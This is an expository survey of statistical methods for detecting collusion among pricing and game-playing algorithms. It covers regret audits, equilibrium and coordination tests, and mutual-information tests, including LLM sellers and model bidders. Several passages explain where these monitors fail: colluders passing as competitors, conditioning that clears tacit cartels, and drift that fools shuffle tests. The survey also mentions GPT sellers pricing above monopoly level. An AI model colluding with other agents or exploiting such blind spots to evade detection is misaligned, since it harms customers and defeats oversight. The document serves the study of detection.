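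When every seller's calibrated regret shrinks towards zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game, in which each price is the seller's best choice given what it knew at the time. A seller whose regret stays high may be colluding or may just be bad at setting prices, and the audit cannot distinguish the two. Hartline and colleagues accept this, arguing that a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use an algorithm that fails to optimise when better ones are readily available. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes Blum and Mansour's method for converting any algorithm with vanishing external regret into one with vanishing calibrated regret, so compliance is at least technically feasible.

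### What the seller must log

The table above shows what A would have sold at every price, but a real record shows only what A sold at the price it charged. To fill this gap, Hartline and colleagues require the seller to log each round's price, the quantity sold, and the probabilities from which its algorithm drew the price.

The auditor can use those probabilities to estimate sales at the other prices. If A charges €12 on a random 5% of busy days and sells 24 copies on each, the auditor counts 24/0.05 = 480 copies for each of those days and none for the other busy days. The average over all busy days is then 24, which is the correct figure. Estimates are noisier for prices the seller rarely charges, so the auditor adds an error margin that grows as the probabilities shrink. The seller passes if its estimated regret plus this margin is at most twice a target level r. Even an honest seller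 fails if it does not experiment enough.

In the 2024 version, every price must have some chance of appearing in every round. An algorithm that doesn't already do this can comply by picking a price at random in a small share of rounds, which loses it some profit. The 2025 version drops the requirement because a shop may have reasons never to charge certain prices, such as a preference for €2.99 over €3.00. For a price that the seller never uses, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the data allow. Demand does not rise with price, so sales at €12 can be no higher than at €10. If A used only €10 and €14 on busy days, the auditor would assume that €12 sells 28 copies instead of 24, and would estimate the gain from replacing €14 with €12 at €48 a day instead of €24. Regret calculated this way is called the seller's pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with its record.

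A shop that charges €14 every day for a year would fail this audit because it cannot show that lower prices would have earned less, and a shop that charges €10 every day would also fail because it cannot show that higher prices would have lost it customers. Most tests give a seller with a flat price the benefit of the doubt, since the price gives the monitor no evidence, but this audit puts the burden of proof on the seller. Hartline and colleagues show that any audit that is sure to fail sellers with high regret must also fail some honest sellers whose records contain too little information.

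### Unknown costs

Regret depends on the seller's cost, which the auditor seldom knows. The audit therefore uses plausible regret, which is the lowest regret the seller could have at any cost within a range that the auditor accepts:

$$R^{*} = \min_{c\,\in\,[c_{\text{low}},\,c_{\text{high}}]} R(c).$$

This favors the seller, sometimes by a lot. If the auditor knows only that A pays between €5 and €9 for the book, A's plausible regret is €1.36 a day instead of the true €12. This is because A's prices would look almost ideal at a cost of about €8.36.

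The 2025 paper reports the same problem in a simulation. In each of 100 runs, two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 chose among 19 prices for a million rounds. They mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the cost would flag this seller, but one who thought the cost could be 0.3 would not. The seller's algorithm used its true cost, so the low regret at 0.3 did not come from deception. More data would not help, because the pattern was similar when Hartline and colleagues calculated regret from the exact demand.

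Their remedy is to narrow the range by investigating what costs are reasonable in the market, or to require suppliers of pricing software to log the cost each customer enters. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) instead looks for signs of collusion in the structure of the algorithms' responses, which requires no knowledge of costs, demand or a benchmark price. But a regulator would need to know how the algorithms would respond, and a sales record reveals only part of this.

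### How many rounds the audit needs

Let m be the number of possible prices, p̄ the highest of them, θ the smallest probability with which the seller uses any price that it uses at all, and η the error rate that the auditor will tolerate. Hartline and colleagues prove that

$$T \ \ge\ 2\ln\!\frac{2m^2}{\eta}\,\left(\frac{m\,\bar p}{r}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{1}{\theta}+1\right)^{2}$$

rounds are enough. With that much data, a seller whose pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − η, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with the same probability. Between those levels the theorem promises nothing.

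The formula gives about 432 million rounds, or almost 14 years at one round per second, for three prices, a target of 5% of the highest price, an error rate of 5%, and a seller that uses each price in at least 1% of rounds. Experimenting more would reduce the number of rounds, but random prices add regret.

For the simulated market above, with r = 0.006 and random choices spread evenly over the 19 prices, the formula gives about 600 trillion rounds. Hartline and colleagues simulated one million. After a million rounds the official error margin would be about 150, in a market where no seller can earn more than 1 per round, so every seller would fail the audit. The results on unknown costs must therefore rest on the regret estimates without the margin. The formula covers the worst case, including demand that changes in the least helpful way, so those estimates may well be accurate and real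 audits may need far less data, but nobody has yet shown how much less. Hartline and colleagues call the bound large and see the audit as suited to online markets with very frequent transactions.

### High prices with low regret

Another objection is that low regret may not guarantee competitive prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study a market in which one seller commits to a no-regret algorithm, whose average regret approaches zero over time. A second seller then chooses its own pricing rule, and can bring about high prices without ever reacting to the first.

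Suppose all buyers go to the cheaper of two shops, A and B, each copy costs the shops €5, and nobody pays more than €15. Shop B charges €15 on a random 60% of days and €10 on the rest, whatever A does. If A charges €9.99, it wins every sale at a profit of €4.99. If it charges €14.99, it wins 60% of sales at a profit of €9.99, or about €5.99 on average. A's algorithm learns to charge €14.99. Buyers pay about €13 on average, where competition would have brought the price down to about €5. A has no regret, because no other fixed price would have earned it more against B's prices. B earns an average of €2 per buyer, far more than it would in a price war.

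Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that something like this happens with any no-regret algorithm, provided the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. Both sellers then earn a fixed share of the monopoly profit. The proofs guarantee only small shares, but numerical evidence indicates that the price is at least about 74% of the monopoly price. If the first seller's algorithm also has vanishing calibrated regret, the second can draw its prices with fixed probabilities chosen so that neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm. The high price then does not depend on threats or a failure to optimise, the two explanations economists usually give.

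Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller, B, would fail the audit. In the example, B could have charged €14.98 every day and won every sale from A, making a profit of €9.98 per buyer instead of €2, so its regret is large. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree that prices become competitive if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret.

This answers the objection if the regulator audits every seller, but not if it has only A's record, which shows nothing suspicious. The reply also commits the regulator to treating B as collusive, which is debatable because B threatens nobody and has made no mistake. B's regret is high only because the formula holds A's prices fixed. If B did charge €14.98 every day, A would soon learn to undercut it, and the profit of €9.98 would disappear. Hartline and colleagues hold that a seller should respond to the market as it finds it, and they regard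 profits from steering a rival's future prices as collusive. Anyone who, like Harrington, reserves the word "collusion" for reward and punishment would count B as a false positive.

### Auditing many sellers

The formula for T does not include the number of sellers, n. Rivals matter only through their effect on the audited seller's demand, so the guarantee requires no more data per seller in a market of a thousand than in a market of two. Courthoud's calculation scales this well only if the agent's state leaves out its rivals' prices. Otherwise the monitor has to fill a table that, like the agent's own, grows exponentially with the number of sellers.

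The number of audits does grow with n, and so does the number of false accusations. At an error rate of 5%, up to 50 of 1,000 honest sellers would fail by chance. Dividing the error rate by the number of sellers, a standard correction when running many tests, would keep the chance of even one such failure below 5%. This would require fairly few extra rounds, because the error rate enters the formula through a logarithm. In the three-price example, each seller would need 2.2 times as many rounds. But the correction protects only sellers that price well and experiment enough. If 200 honest shops bought the same badly tuned software, all 200 could fail, however low the error rate was set.

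Auditing sellers one at a time has an advantage when the monitor can see only some of them. A test that compares two colluders needs both records, and a monitor that sees each seller with probability 0.3 rarely has both. If both colluders have high regret, either record is enough, and the same monitor has at least one of them 51% of the time. If only one has high regret, as with shop B above, the monitor has that seller's record 30% of the time. However, a failed audit does not reveal who the seller was coordinating with, so the monitor has to compare several sellers' records to find out.

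## Tests of whether a group's actions fit competition or coordination

A monitor that has every seller's record can test the group as a whole. It can start by assuming either that the sellers compete or that they coordinate, then look for evidence against that assumption in the record. The choice matters because a standard statistical test limits only the chance of wrongly rejecting the starting assumption. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2020) starts from competition, while *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) starts from coordination.

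### Starting from competition

Some earlier tests for collusion in auctions assumed that honest bidders play an exact equilibrium. Hespanhol and Aswani argue that this assumption leads to too many false positives, because firms make mistakes and the monitor's model of them is never quite right. Their test counts sellers as competitive if their prices are usually close to the one-shot equilibrium and only occasionally far from it.

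In the simplest case, two sellers each set one price, up to a ceiling. The regulator sees the prices and a demand shock, such as a school holiday, but no sales or profits. Let mᵢ be the change in seller i's profit per unit of price if it raises its price slightly and its rival does nothing. The prices p are within ε of equilibrium if

$$\sum_i m_i(p)\,(p_i'-p_i)\ \le\ \varepsilon \quad \text{for all permitted prices } p'.$$

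The left side estimates what the sellers would gain in total by moving from p to p′, each taking the other's price as fixed. At an exact equilibrium nobody can gain, so ε is zero. Mathematicians call a condition of this form a variational inequality, and usually know the mᵢ and solve for the prices. The regulator knows the prices and has to work back to the mᵢ, which makes this an inverse variational inequality. The test has five steps:

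1. Assume a form for demand, for example that each seller's sales depend linearly on both prices and the shock.
2. Choose the coefficients that make the total of the ε's over all rounds as small as possible. Their scale has to be fixed in advance, since setting them all to zero would make any price look like an equilibrium.
3. Note the ε left over in each round, called the residual. A seller below the ceiling contributes its price times the profit it could gain per unit of price cut.
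4. Compare the residuals with the distribution that honest mistakes should follow. Hespanhol and Aswani's experiments use an exponential distribution, in which small mistakes are common and large ones rare, with the same mean as the residuals.
5. Reject competition if the two differ too much.

The last two steps use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. This is the largest gap, across all values d, between the share of residuals below d and the share that the exponential distribution predicts. Because the regulator estimated the distribution's mean from the same data, the two shares match better than they otherwise would. The threshold therefore comes from a stricter table that the statistician Hubert Lilliefors compiled for this situation.

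Hespanhol and Aswani simulated two sellers who either competed or maximised their joint profit. They used one run for each of eight record lengths and a significance level of 5%. The table shows five of the eight lengths.

| Rounds | Threshold | Gap, competing | Gap, colluding | Mean residual, competing | Mean residual, colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.325 | 0.317 | 0.261 | 0.030 | 8.3 |
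| 20 | 0.234 | 0.206 | 0.263 | 0.036 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 0.150 | 0.089 | 0.301 | 0.050 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.322 | 0.053 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 0.047 | 0.022 | 0.335 | 0.050 | 3.3 |

All eight competing pairs passed the test, and seven of the eight colluding pairs failed. The colluding pair that passed had only ten rounds. Each setting was run only once, so these results should not be read as error rates. A test that wrongly flagged one in five competing pairs would still pass all eight 17% of the time.

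The test missed the colluding pair because it uses only the shape of the distribution of residuals, as the regulator does not know how large honest mistakes are. The colluders' mean residual over ten rounds was about 280 times that of the competing pair, so a regulator with even a rough idea of the usual size would have caught them. Long records cause false alarms instead, because the threshold shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds. At a million rounds it is about 0.001, and honest sellers whose mistakes are only roughly exponential would fail.

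The lack of sales data is a more basic weakness. In the simulated market, on a day with an average shock, seller 1 charges the maximum of 8 whether or not the two collude. Seller 2's sales are 13 units, plus 0.4 times seller 1's price, minus 3 times its own price. It would charge 2.70 in competition and 3.37 to maximise joint profit. But if the 0.4 were 0.9, its competitive price would be 3.37, so a regulator that sees only prices cannot tell whether a seller charging 3.37 is competing or colluding.

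The same substitution works for both sellers and for every shock, so in a linear market without noise, perfect colluders would pass as competitors whose products are closer substitutes. It is unclear why Hespanhol and Aswani's colluders still failed the test, but the reason may be that the simulated demand included random noise that the regulator did not observe. With sales figures, the regulator could estimate demand directly, which would remove most of the ambiguity. If the regulator knew the true demand, the colluders' residual on an average day would be about 13.5, compared with an average of 0.05 for honest sellers.

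### Agents that are still learning

Sellers can also be far from equilibrium because they are still learning. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents took 850,000 rounds on average to settle. A test that assumes small, stable mistakes would probably reject competition during much of that time, whether the agents were heading toward a competitive or a collusive price. Hespanhol and Aswani leave learning agents to future work.

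Even a little learning can cause a false alarm. Suppose two honest sellers make exponentially distributed mistakes throughout, but their average mistake is ten times larger in the first half of the record than in the second. Their combined residuals do not follow an exponential distribution. Even if the regulator recovered them perfectly, the gap would be about 0.22, above the threshold of 0.192 for 30 rounds. The monitor would usually flag these sellers as colluding after 30 rounds, and almost always after a few hundred.

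One remedy is to split the record into successive periods and compare the size of the residuals in each. The residuals should shrink towards zero if the sellers are learning to compete, and stay large or grow if they are colluding. This works only if the regulator has a good estimate of demand. It also delays detection, and because prices can start to rise long before the agents' behaviour settles, some of the harm will occur before the regulator detects the collusion.

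### Starting from coordination

Snow and Krishnamurthy want to help a radar operator tell whether tracked drones are coordinating. They define coordination as Pareto efficiency, meaning no drone can do better without another doing worse. Each drone has its own objective, but together they must keep the radar's average measurement precision below a limit, so each drone's manoeuvres restrict what the others can do.

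The same mathematics describes agents that share a budget. Suppose two agents, A and B, buy processor hours and storage from a joint account. On day t the prices are pₜ, and agent i buys the bundle xₜⁱ. The group coordinates if its purchases maximise a weighted sum of the agents' utilities within the budget. The monitor does not know the utilities, so it checks whether any increasing and concave utility functions could explain the purchases. Increasing means that more is always better, and concave means that each extra unit adds no more than the last.

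The monitor does not need to search through functions. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, which others later extended to groups, reduces the problem to finding numbers uₜⁱ and λₜⁱ > 0 such that

$$u_s^i-u_t^i\ \le\ \lambda_t^i\; p_t\cdot(x_s^i-x_t^i)$$

for every agent i and every pair of days s and t. Here uₜⁱ is the utility that agent i gets from its bundle on day t, and λₜⁱ is what one more euro would have been worth to it that day. The last factor is the extra cost, at day t's prices, of the bundle it bought on day s. If that bundle would have cost more, it may be better than the one the agent chose, but by no more than the extra money was worth. If it would have cost less, it must be worse, because otherwise the agent would have bought it and had money to spare. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*,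 derives the inequality from concavity: a concave function never rises above its tangent, and at the chosen bundle the slope of the tangent is λ times the prices.

All the unknowns enter linearly, so a linear program can check whether a solution exists. With n agents and T days, the program has nT(T − 1) inequalities and 2nT unknowns. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* that some utility functions will always explain a single day of actions, so the smallest useful record covers two days.

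Suppose a processor hour costs €1 and a unit of storage costs €2 on day 1, and the prices are swapped on day 2.

| | Hours and storage, day 1 | Hours and storage, day 2 | Cost of each day's bundle | Cost at the other day's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 1 | 1 and 4 | €6 | €9 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 | €7 | €5 |

On either day, the other day's bundle would have cost A €3 more. Its two inequalities are

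$$u_2^A-u_1^A\le 3\lambda_1^A,\qquad u_1^A-u_2^A\le 3\lambda_2^A,$$

and setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies them. Agent B bought more of whatever was expensive, so the other day's bundle would have cost it €2 less each time:

$$u_2^B-u_1^B\le -2\lambda_1^B,\qquad u_1^B-u_2^B\le -2\lambda_2^B.$$

Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ᴮ + λ₂ᴮ), which is impossible because both λ's are positive. No utility function explains B's purchases, so the monitor concludes that the group did not coordinate. If B had bought 3 hours and 2 units of storage on day 1, and 2 hours and 3 units on day 2, the differences would have been +€1 and the group would have passed the test.

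But each inequality uses only one agent's record, so the test cannot identify which agents are coordinating with each other. A and B would also pass if they acted independently and each spent its own budget sensibly. Snow and Krishnamurthy present the test as a way to distinguish coordinating drones from drones with independent policies, but it can do so only when the independent drones behave inconsistently.

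A stricter version of the test would use the same λₜ for all agents on a given day. Snow and Krishnamurthy state the theorem for groups whose weights stay fixed, while Krishnamurthy lets the weights change from day to day, and the inequalities guarantee only the weaker property. Suppose A buys 1 hour and 1 unit of storage on day 1, then 4 hours and 1 unit of storage on day 2. B buys 1 hour and 4 units of storage on day 1, then 1 hour and 1 unit of storage on day 2. Both pass the test, and the group spends €12 each day, but on either day it could have made the other day's purchases for €9. No fixed weights can explain this record, because the group would have to prefer each day's purchases to the other's. The stricter test would rule this case out. Independent agents could still pass it by chance, but less easily.

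### Noisy records

If the monitor measures the bundles with some error, even a perfectly coordinated group may violate the inequalities. Snow and Krishnamurthy therefore calculate the smallest allowance Φ, in the units of the budget, that makes all the inequalities hold when the monitor adds it to every cost difference. They then

1. simulate the measurement noise many times, which requires knowing its distribution,
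2. record in each simulation the most by which the noise could distort any cost difference, for any agent and any two days, and
3. accept coordination if the share of simulated distortions above Φ is larger than a chosen level γ, and otherwise reject it.

In a coordinated group, Φ cannot exceed the distortion present in the record, so the probability of wrongly rejecting coordination is at most γ. When the test is used to look for collusion, its power (the probability of detecting a coordinated group) is therefore at least 1 − γ. There is no corresponding limit on the probability of falsely flagging agents that do not coordinate. Hespanhol and Aswani's test has a nominal limit on false accusations but none on missed collusion.

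Snow and Krishnamurthy simulated three agents and ten observations, with 300 runs. When the agents coordinated, the share in step 3 stayed at 1 at every noise level they tried. When the agents acted at random, the share rose with the noise, so the detector became more likely to misclassify them as coordinated. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest setting γ close to 1 at these noise levels to prevent this. The guarantee would then ensure only a power close to 0, so the monitor would be relying on the simulation instead.

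The simulation is also an easy test, because agents that choose at random are the least likely to satisfy the inequalities. A fairer comparison would use agents that each pursue their own interest, and many of those would probably satisfy them too. The paper reports no false-positive rates and no results for other numbers of agents or observations. Many learning agents also begin by choosing at random, so a group that is still learning to coordinate would often fail this test and escape detection.

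### What the monitor must know, vary and see

Hespanhol and Aswani's regulator must know the form of demand, the permitted prices, the shocks and the shape of honest mistakes. Snow and Krishnamurthy's monitor needs no formula for the utilities, but it must know the constraint that the agents share. Their linear program also assumes that each agent's utility depends only on its own bundle. This is plausible for storage, but bookshop A's profit depends on B's price, so the program does not apply to price competition without modification.

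Krishnamurthy describes a related test of equilibrium play that allows agents to affect each other. It uses one number φₜ for the whole group on each day, instead of one per agent, and adds up the agents' cost terms:

$$\varphi_s-\varphi_t\ \le\ \sum_i \lambda_t^i\; p_t\cdot(x_s^i-x_t^i).$$

This test works for potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from changing its own action. Congestion games, in which players compete for the same roads or network links, are an example. For games in general, Krishnamurthy warns that the test's conditions may hold for every possible record, in which case the test could never rule out equilibrium. In a potential game, players who care only about themselves can maximise one function together as if they had a common goal, so joint optimisation is weak evidence of coordination.

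Both approaches need conditions that vary. If the prices of storage and processor hours never changed and each agent always spent the same amount, every cost difference would be zero and any purchases would pass the test. Hespanhol and Aswani's regulator can wait for demand shocks if it can observe them. A radar operator can do better by choosing its signals, and Krishnamurthy gives an algorithm for a single agent that adjusts them step by step to reduce the chance that inconsistent behaviour passes. A competition authority can rarely change sellers' costs for a test, though a platform could vary its fees.

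Missing agents affect the two tests differently. A seller's best price depends on its rivals' prices, so an unseen rival in Hespanhol and Aswani's test acts as an unobserved demand shock and can make honest sellers look collusive. This problem is more likely in larger markets. A monitor that sees each of ten sellers independently with probability 0.9 has all ten records only 35% of the time. In the linear program, a missing agent only removes some inequalities, so if the visible agents fail the test, the full group would fail too. The full group might still fail even if the visible agents pass.

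Krishnamurthy also covers a case between these, in which the monitor knows the group's total purchases but only a minimum for each agent. The monitor then searches for a division of the total that satisfies the inequalities. This requires a yes-or-no variable for each agent and each pair of days, which makes the problem much harder to solve. The more freedom the monitor has in dividing the total, the easier it is for the group to pass the test.

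Neither test has published results for large populations. Hespanhol and Aswani's method extends in principle to any number of sellers, but its experiments had only two. Its residual is a sum over all sellers, so in a group of a hundred, the others' honest mistakes could easily hide two colluders. The linear program is still manageable with 100 agents and ten observations, which require 9,000 inequalities, but there is no evidence on its accuracy at that size.

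### Efficient groups and harmful ones

Even a perfect test for joint efficiency could not identify harmful collusion, because it considers only the group's members. Snow and Krishnamurthy say their method also applies to mobile base stations that share spectrum, vehicles that drive in convoy and generators that supply one grid. The operators of these systems want them to coordinate, and customers usually benefit. A cartel that shares out its profits without waste would pass the same test. Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion requires a victim, but the linear program used in the test does not represent one.

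The result can also depend on whom the monitor counts as part of the group. Two bookshops that both charge €14 may be efficient as a pair, since neither can earn more without the other earning less. If the group includes the buyers, the same price is usually inefficient, because some people go without the book even though they would have paid more than it costs the shop. To include the buyers, the monitor would have to know what the book was worth to them.

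Harmful coordination can be inefficient too. The GPT sellers in Lee's experiment priced above the monopoly level, which harmed their customers without maximising the sellers' joint profit. To show harm, a monitor has to compare the victims' position with a competitive benchmark, which the linear program does not provide.

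## Shared information between players' moves: rock-paper-scissors and poker

A monitor without data on demand, costs or budgets can still check whether two agents' actions are more closely related than chance would explain. In *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) do this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about another's. They report that it detects varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and that an extension of the method works in poker.

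The mutual information between the moves of players A and B is

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where p(a, b) is the probability that A plays a and B plays b in the same round, and p(a) and p(b) are the probabilities of each move on its own. If the players choose independently, p(a, b) equals p(a)p(b), every logarithm is zero, and so is the sum. If A plays all three moves equally often and B always copies A, the mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

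Suppose A, B and C play in a rock-paper-scissors league, and A secretly sends B hints about its next move. A plays each move a third of the time. B matches A's move half the time and plays each of the other two a quarter of the time. Each of the three matching combinations then has probability 1/6 and each of the six others 1/12, whereas independent play would give 1/9 to all nine. The mutual information is

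$$3\cdot\tfrac16\log_2\tfrac{1/6}{1/9}+6\cdot\tfrac1{12}\log_2\tfrac{1/12}{1/9}\approx 0.292-0.208\approx 0.085 \text{ bits}.$$

A and B each play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time overall, so neither player's record looks unusual on its own, and only comparing the two records reveals the link.

The formula's result doesn't depend on which moves go together. If B instead played the move that loses to A's half the time, to lift A above C in the league table, the result would again be 0.085 bits. The monitor therefore doesn't need to guess the colluders' scheme, but the result doesn't measure harm. If players gain a point for each opponent they beat and lose one for each that beats them, matching A's moves doesn't help the pair, because on average they take the same number of points from C as they would without the hints.

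### How many rounds it takes

The monitor doesn't know the true probabilities and has to use the shares it finds in T rounds. Even when the players are honest, these shares never quite equal the product p(a)p(b), and every mismatch pushes the estimate above zero, because mutual information cannot be negative. If A has m_A possible moves and B has m_B, the average excess in a long record is approximately

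$$\frac{(m_A-1)(m_B-1)}{2T\ln 2}=\frac{4}{2T\ln 2}\approx\frac{2.9}{T}\ \text{bits}.$$

After 34 rounds, honest pairs therefore average an estimated 0.085 bits, the same as the true value for the colluding pair. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses several standard remedies for this bias, such as sorting actions into fewer categories and applying the Miller-Madow correction, which subtracts an estimate of the average excess. The correction does not remove the scatter around that average, and about 40% of honest pairs would exceed 0.085 bits in an uncorrected 34-round record.

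Bonjour and colleagues' abstract gives no error rates or record lengths. Under the standard large-sample approximation for the simplest case, a monitor has a 5% false-positive rate if it raises an alarm when the shared information estimated from T rounds exceeds 6.8/T bits. The table gives the approximate number of rounds needed for 80% power.

| How often B matches A | Mutual information | Rounds, 5% false positives | Rounds, 0.1% false positives |
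|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.014 bits | 610 | 1,200 |
| 50% | 0.085 bits | 100 | 200 |
| 60% | 0.214 bits | 40 | 80 |

Lowering the false-positive rate fifty-fold only about doubles the number of rounds needed, while weaker collusion increases it much more. Missing moves also increase it greatly. If the monitor records a random 30% of each player's moves, a test that would need 100 complete rounds needs about 1,100, because it can use only rounds in which both players' moves were recorded.

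Coarse records hinder detection less here. If the log shows only whether each player chose rock, the mutual information falls by about half, to 0.044 bits. But the smaller table of outcomes also reduces bias and scatter, so the monitor needs about 130 rounds instead of 100. Finely divided actions increase bias and scatter. For two sellers with 15 prices each, as in Calvano and colleagues' market, the average excess is about 141/T bits.

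### Honest players whose moves go together

All of this assumes that honest players' moves are independent, which is often false. Suppose A and B have never communicated, but each has noticed that C tends to repeat its last move. Each plays the move that beats C's last move two-thirds of the time, and each of the other two moves one-sixth of the time. If C plays all three moves equally often, A and B match in exactly half the rounds, and their mutual information is again 0.085 bits. The table of their joint moves is identical to that of the colluding pair, so no amount of data on A and B alone could distinguish the two cases.

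C's last move separates them. The monitor can sort the rounds by some public event Z, calculate the mutual information within each group, and average the results:

$$I(A;B\mid Z)=\sum_z p(z)\,I(A;B\mid Z=z).$$

If Z is C's last move, the honest pair's figure drops to zero, while the colluding pair's stays at 0.085 bits, provided they ignore what C did. More generally, when players move at the same time, honest players' choices are independent once the monitor conditions on everything that influenced both. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), which studies teams trained to cooperate, conditions on both agents' current observations for this reason. A monitor outside the system can usually condition only on public information.

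Conditioning on each additional event makes the estimate worse, because the monitor has to fill a separate table for every value of Z. Conditioning on C's last move triples the average excess to 8.7/T bits. Conditioning on the last moves of all three players creates 27 groups, and the monitor needs more than 900 rounds before the average estimate for honest players falls to 0.085 bits. Conditioning on all three players' moves in the last two rounds creates 729 groups, and the monitor needs about 25,000 rounds to reach the same level.

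Conditioning can also remove the evidence of collusion. If A and B had secretly agreed to play against C's last move, their record would look exactly like the honest one, and a monitor that conditioned on that move would clear them. The same is true of tacit collusion between two bookshops that respond only to each other's past prices. Their current prices are independent once the monitor conditions on those past prices, however harshly the shops would punish a price cut. If both charge €14 every day, the mutual information between their prices is zero even without conditioning. The method is therefore much better suited to detecting agents that coordinate through a private channel, in games where they have to keep varying their moves, than to detecting a stable cartel.

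The monitor must also avoid conditioning on something that the players' moves jointly caused. Suppose it examines only the rounds in which at least one of A and B beat C. If A did not beat C in one of these rounds, B must have, so the moves of two independent players appear linked. A league that investigates only the rounds a losing player complains about could create this problem.

### Poker

In poker, players act in turn and cannot see each other's cards. Bonjour and colleagues report that their method also works in poker, but mutual information between actions is harder to interpret there than in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A raises in 20% of hands, and an honest B folds 90% of the time after a raise and 60% of the time otherwise. Their actions share 0.054 bits of information without any collusion, because B responds to A's raises.

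Honest players' moves therefore no longer share zero information, so the monitor needs another baseline. It could compare B's reactions to A with B's reactions to C in similar situations. If B folds strong hands to A's raises but not to C's, it may be avoiding a contest with its partner. But B may also fold more often to A because A rarely bluffs, which is ordinary good play. Folded cards usually stay hidden, and the hands shown at the end are a selected sample, mostly those worth playing.

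An online poker site has a better option because it knows every card. Honest players can learn about each other's cards only from their own cards and the public betting. The site can therefore test whether B's actions depend on A's cards, conditional on B's cards and the public betting. In a fair game, the conditional mutual information between A's cards and B's actions is zero, even though B reacts to every raise. It would be positive if B acted on a secret message about A's hand.

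Poker is difficult because there are so many cases. Players distinguish 169 kinds of two-card starting hand. If B's only choice is whether to fold, and the betting so far has only two possible forms, the average excess with all 169 kinds is roughly 41,000/T bits. Grouping the hands into ten classes of strength reduces it to 130/T, which is still 45 times the figure for rock-paper-scissors. Real betting also has far more than two forms. The site would probably need either very long records or a good model of how honest players bet, and with such a model the method would depend on the game.

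### Comparison with shuffled records

Instead of relying on a formula for the bias, a monitor can measure it from the record itself:

1. Calculate the mutual information between A's and B's moves.
2. Put B's moves in a random order, leave A's as they are, and calculate it again.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or so.
4. Raise an alarm if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

Each shuffled record contains the same moves in the same proportions, so it has the same upward bias, but shuffling removes any connection between particular rounds. Shuffling also works for short records, where the formula is unreliable.

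Shuffling rules out only coincidence. It breaks a connection that comes from C's last move as fully as one that comes from secret hints, so the honest pair who play against C would fail the test. The monitor can combine the two methods by shuffling B's moves only among rounds in which C's last move was the same, but it still has to know about C.

A further problem is that learning agents' habits change over time. Suppose two players in different leagues both play rock 80% of the time in the first half of the season and paper 80% of the time in the second, and split the rest evenly between the other two moves. Their moves share no information within either half, but over the whole season they share 0.23 bits, almost three times as much as the colluders' moves above, although the two players have never met.

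Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how severe this problem can be using pairs of learning agents from separate runs, so neither agent could have influenced the other. The agents experimented less as training went on, as learning agents usually do. The test used transfer entropy, a relative of mutual information that measures how much one agent's past actions help to predict another's next action. With ordinary shuffling and a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the test gave false positives for 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in the other.

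Discarding the early part of training brought these rates down to 3.05% and 11.8%. Shuffling only within blocks of training time worked in both games, with rates of 5.25% and 5.50%. It still detected 82.5% of the artificial links of one strength that Papadopoulos and Psannis added to the first game. But when that game had four learners instead of one, the rate rose to 9.8%. Shuffling within blocks can also hide a real influence that builds up slowly, because the shuffled records keep most of it. These figures are for transfer entropy, but two independently drifting records will distort a same-round test for the same reason, as the two leagues illustrate.

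### Identical software and unseen causes

Neither conditioning nor shuffling helps when the record omits the common cause, such as the agents' own software. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) studied bandit algorithms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two bookshops' choice between €10 and €14. Two identical deterministic algorithms always reached the collusive outcome, because they received the same payoffs and so kept making the same choices. Algorithms that never stopped experimenting at random did not collude in the long run, while those whose randomness faded over time sometimes did.

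Two identical deterministic algorithms have the highest possible mutual information while they are still trying both prices. Whether an alarm would be correct depends on whether the monitor's definition of collusion requires punishment.

Language models are less predictable, and copies of one model are less closely linked. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, had 20 models bid in simulated auctions, each under three prompts. They then removed the part of each bid that the order's public features could explain and correlated what was left. When they accounted for only the two simplest features, the correlation averaged 0.110 between copies of the same model and 0.023 between different models. When they accounted for all six features and their interactions, the average fell by about half between copies, to 0.053, and to almost zero (0.0001) between different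 models.

A correlation of 0.053 is small, equivalent to about 0.002 bits of shared information if the unexplained parts of the bids follow a normal distribution. A test on one pair would need about 2,800 rounds to detect it reliably. The correlation ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 across developers and disappeared when Xu and colleagues made the models' output more random. Shared software alone should therefore cause few false alarms in short records of this kind, but a long enough record would make even this weak correlation statistically significant.

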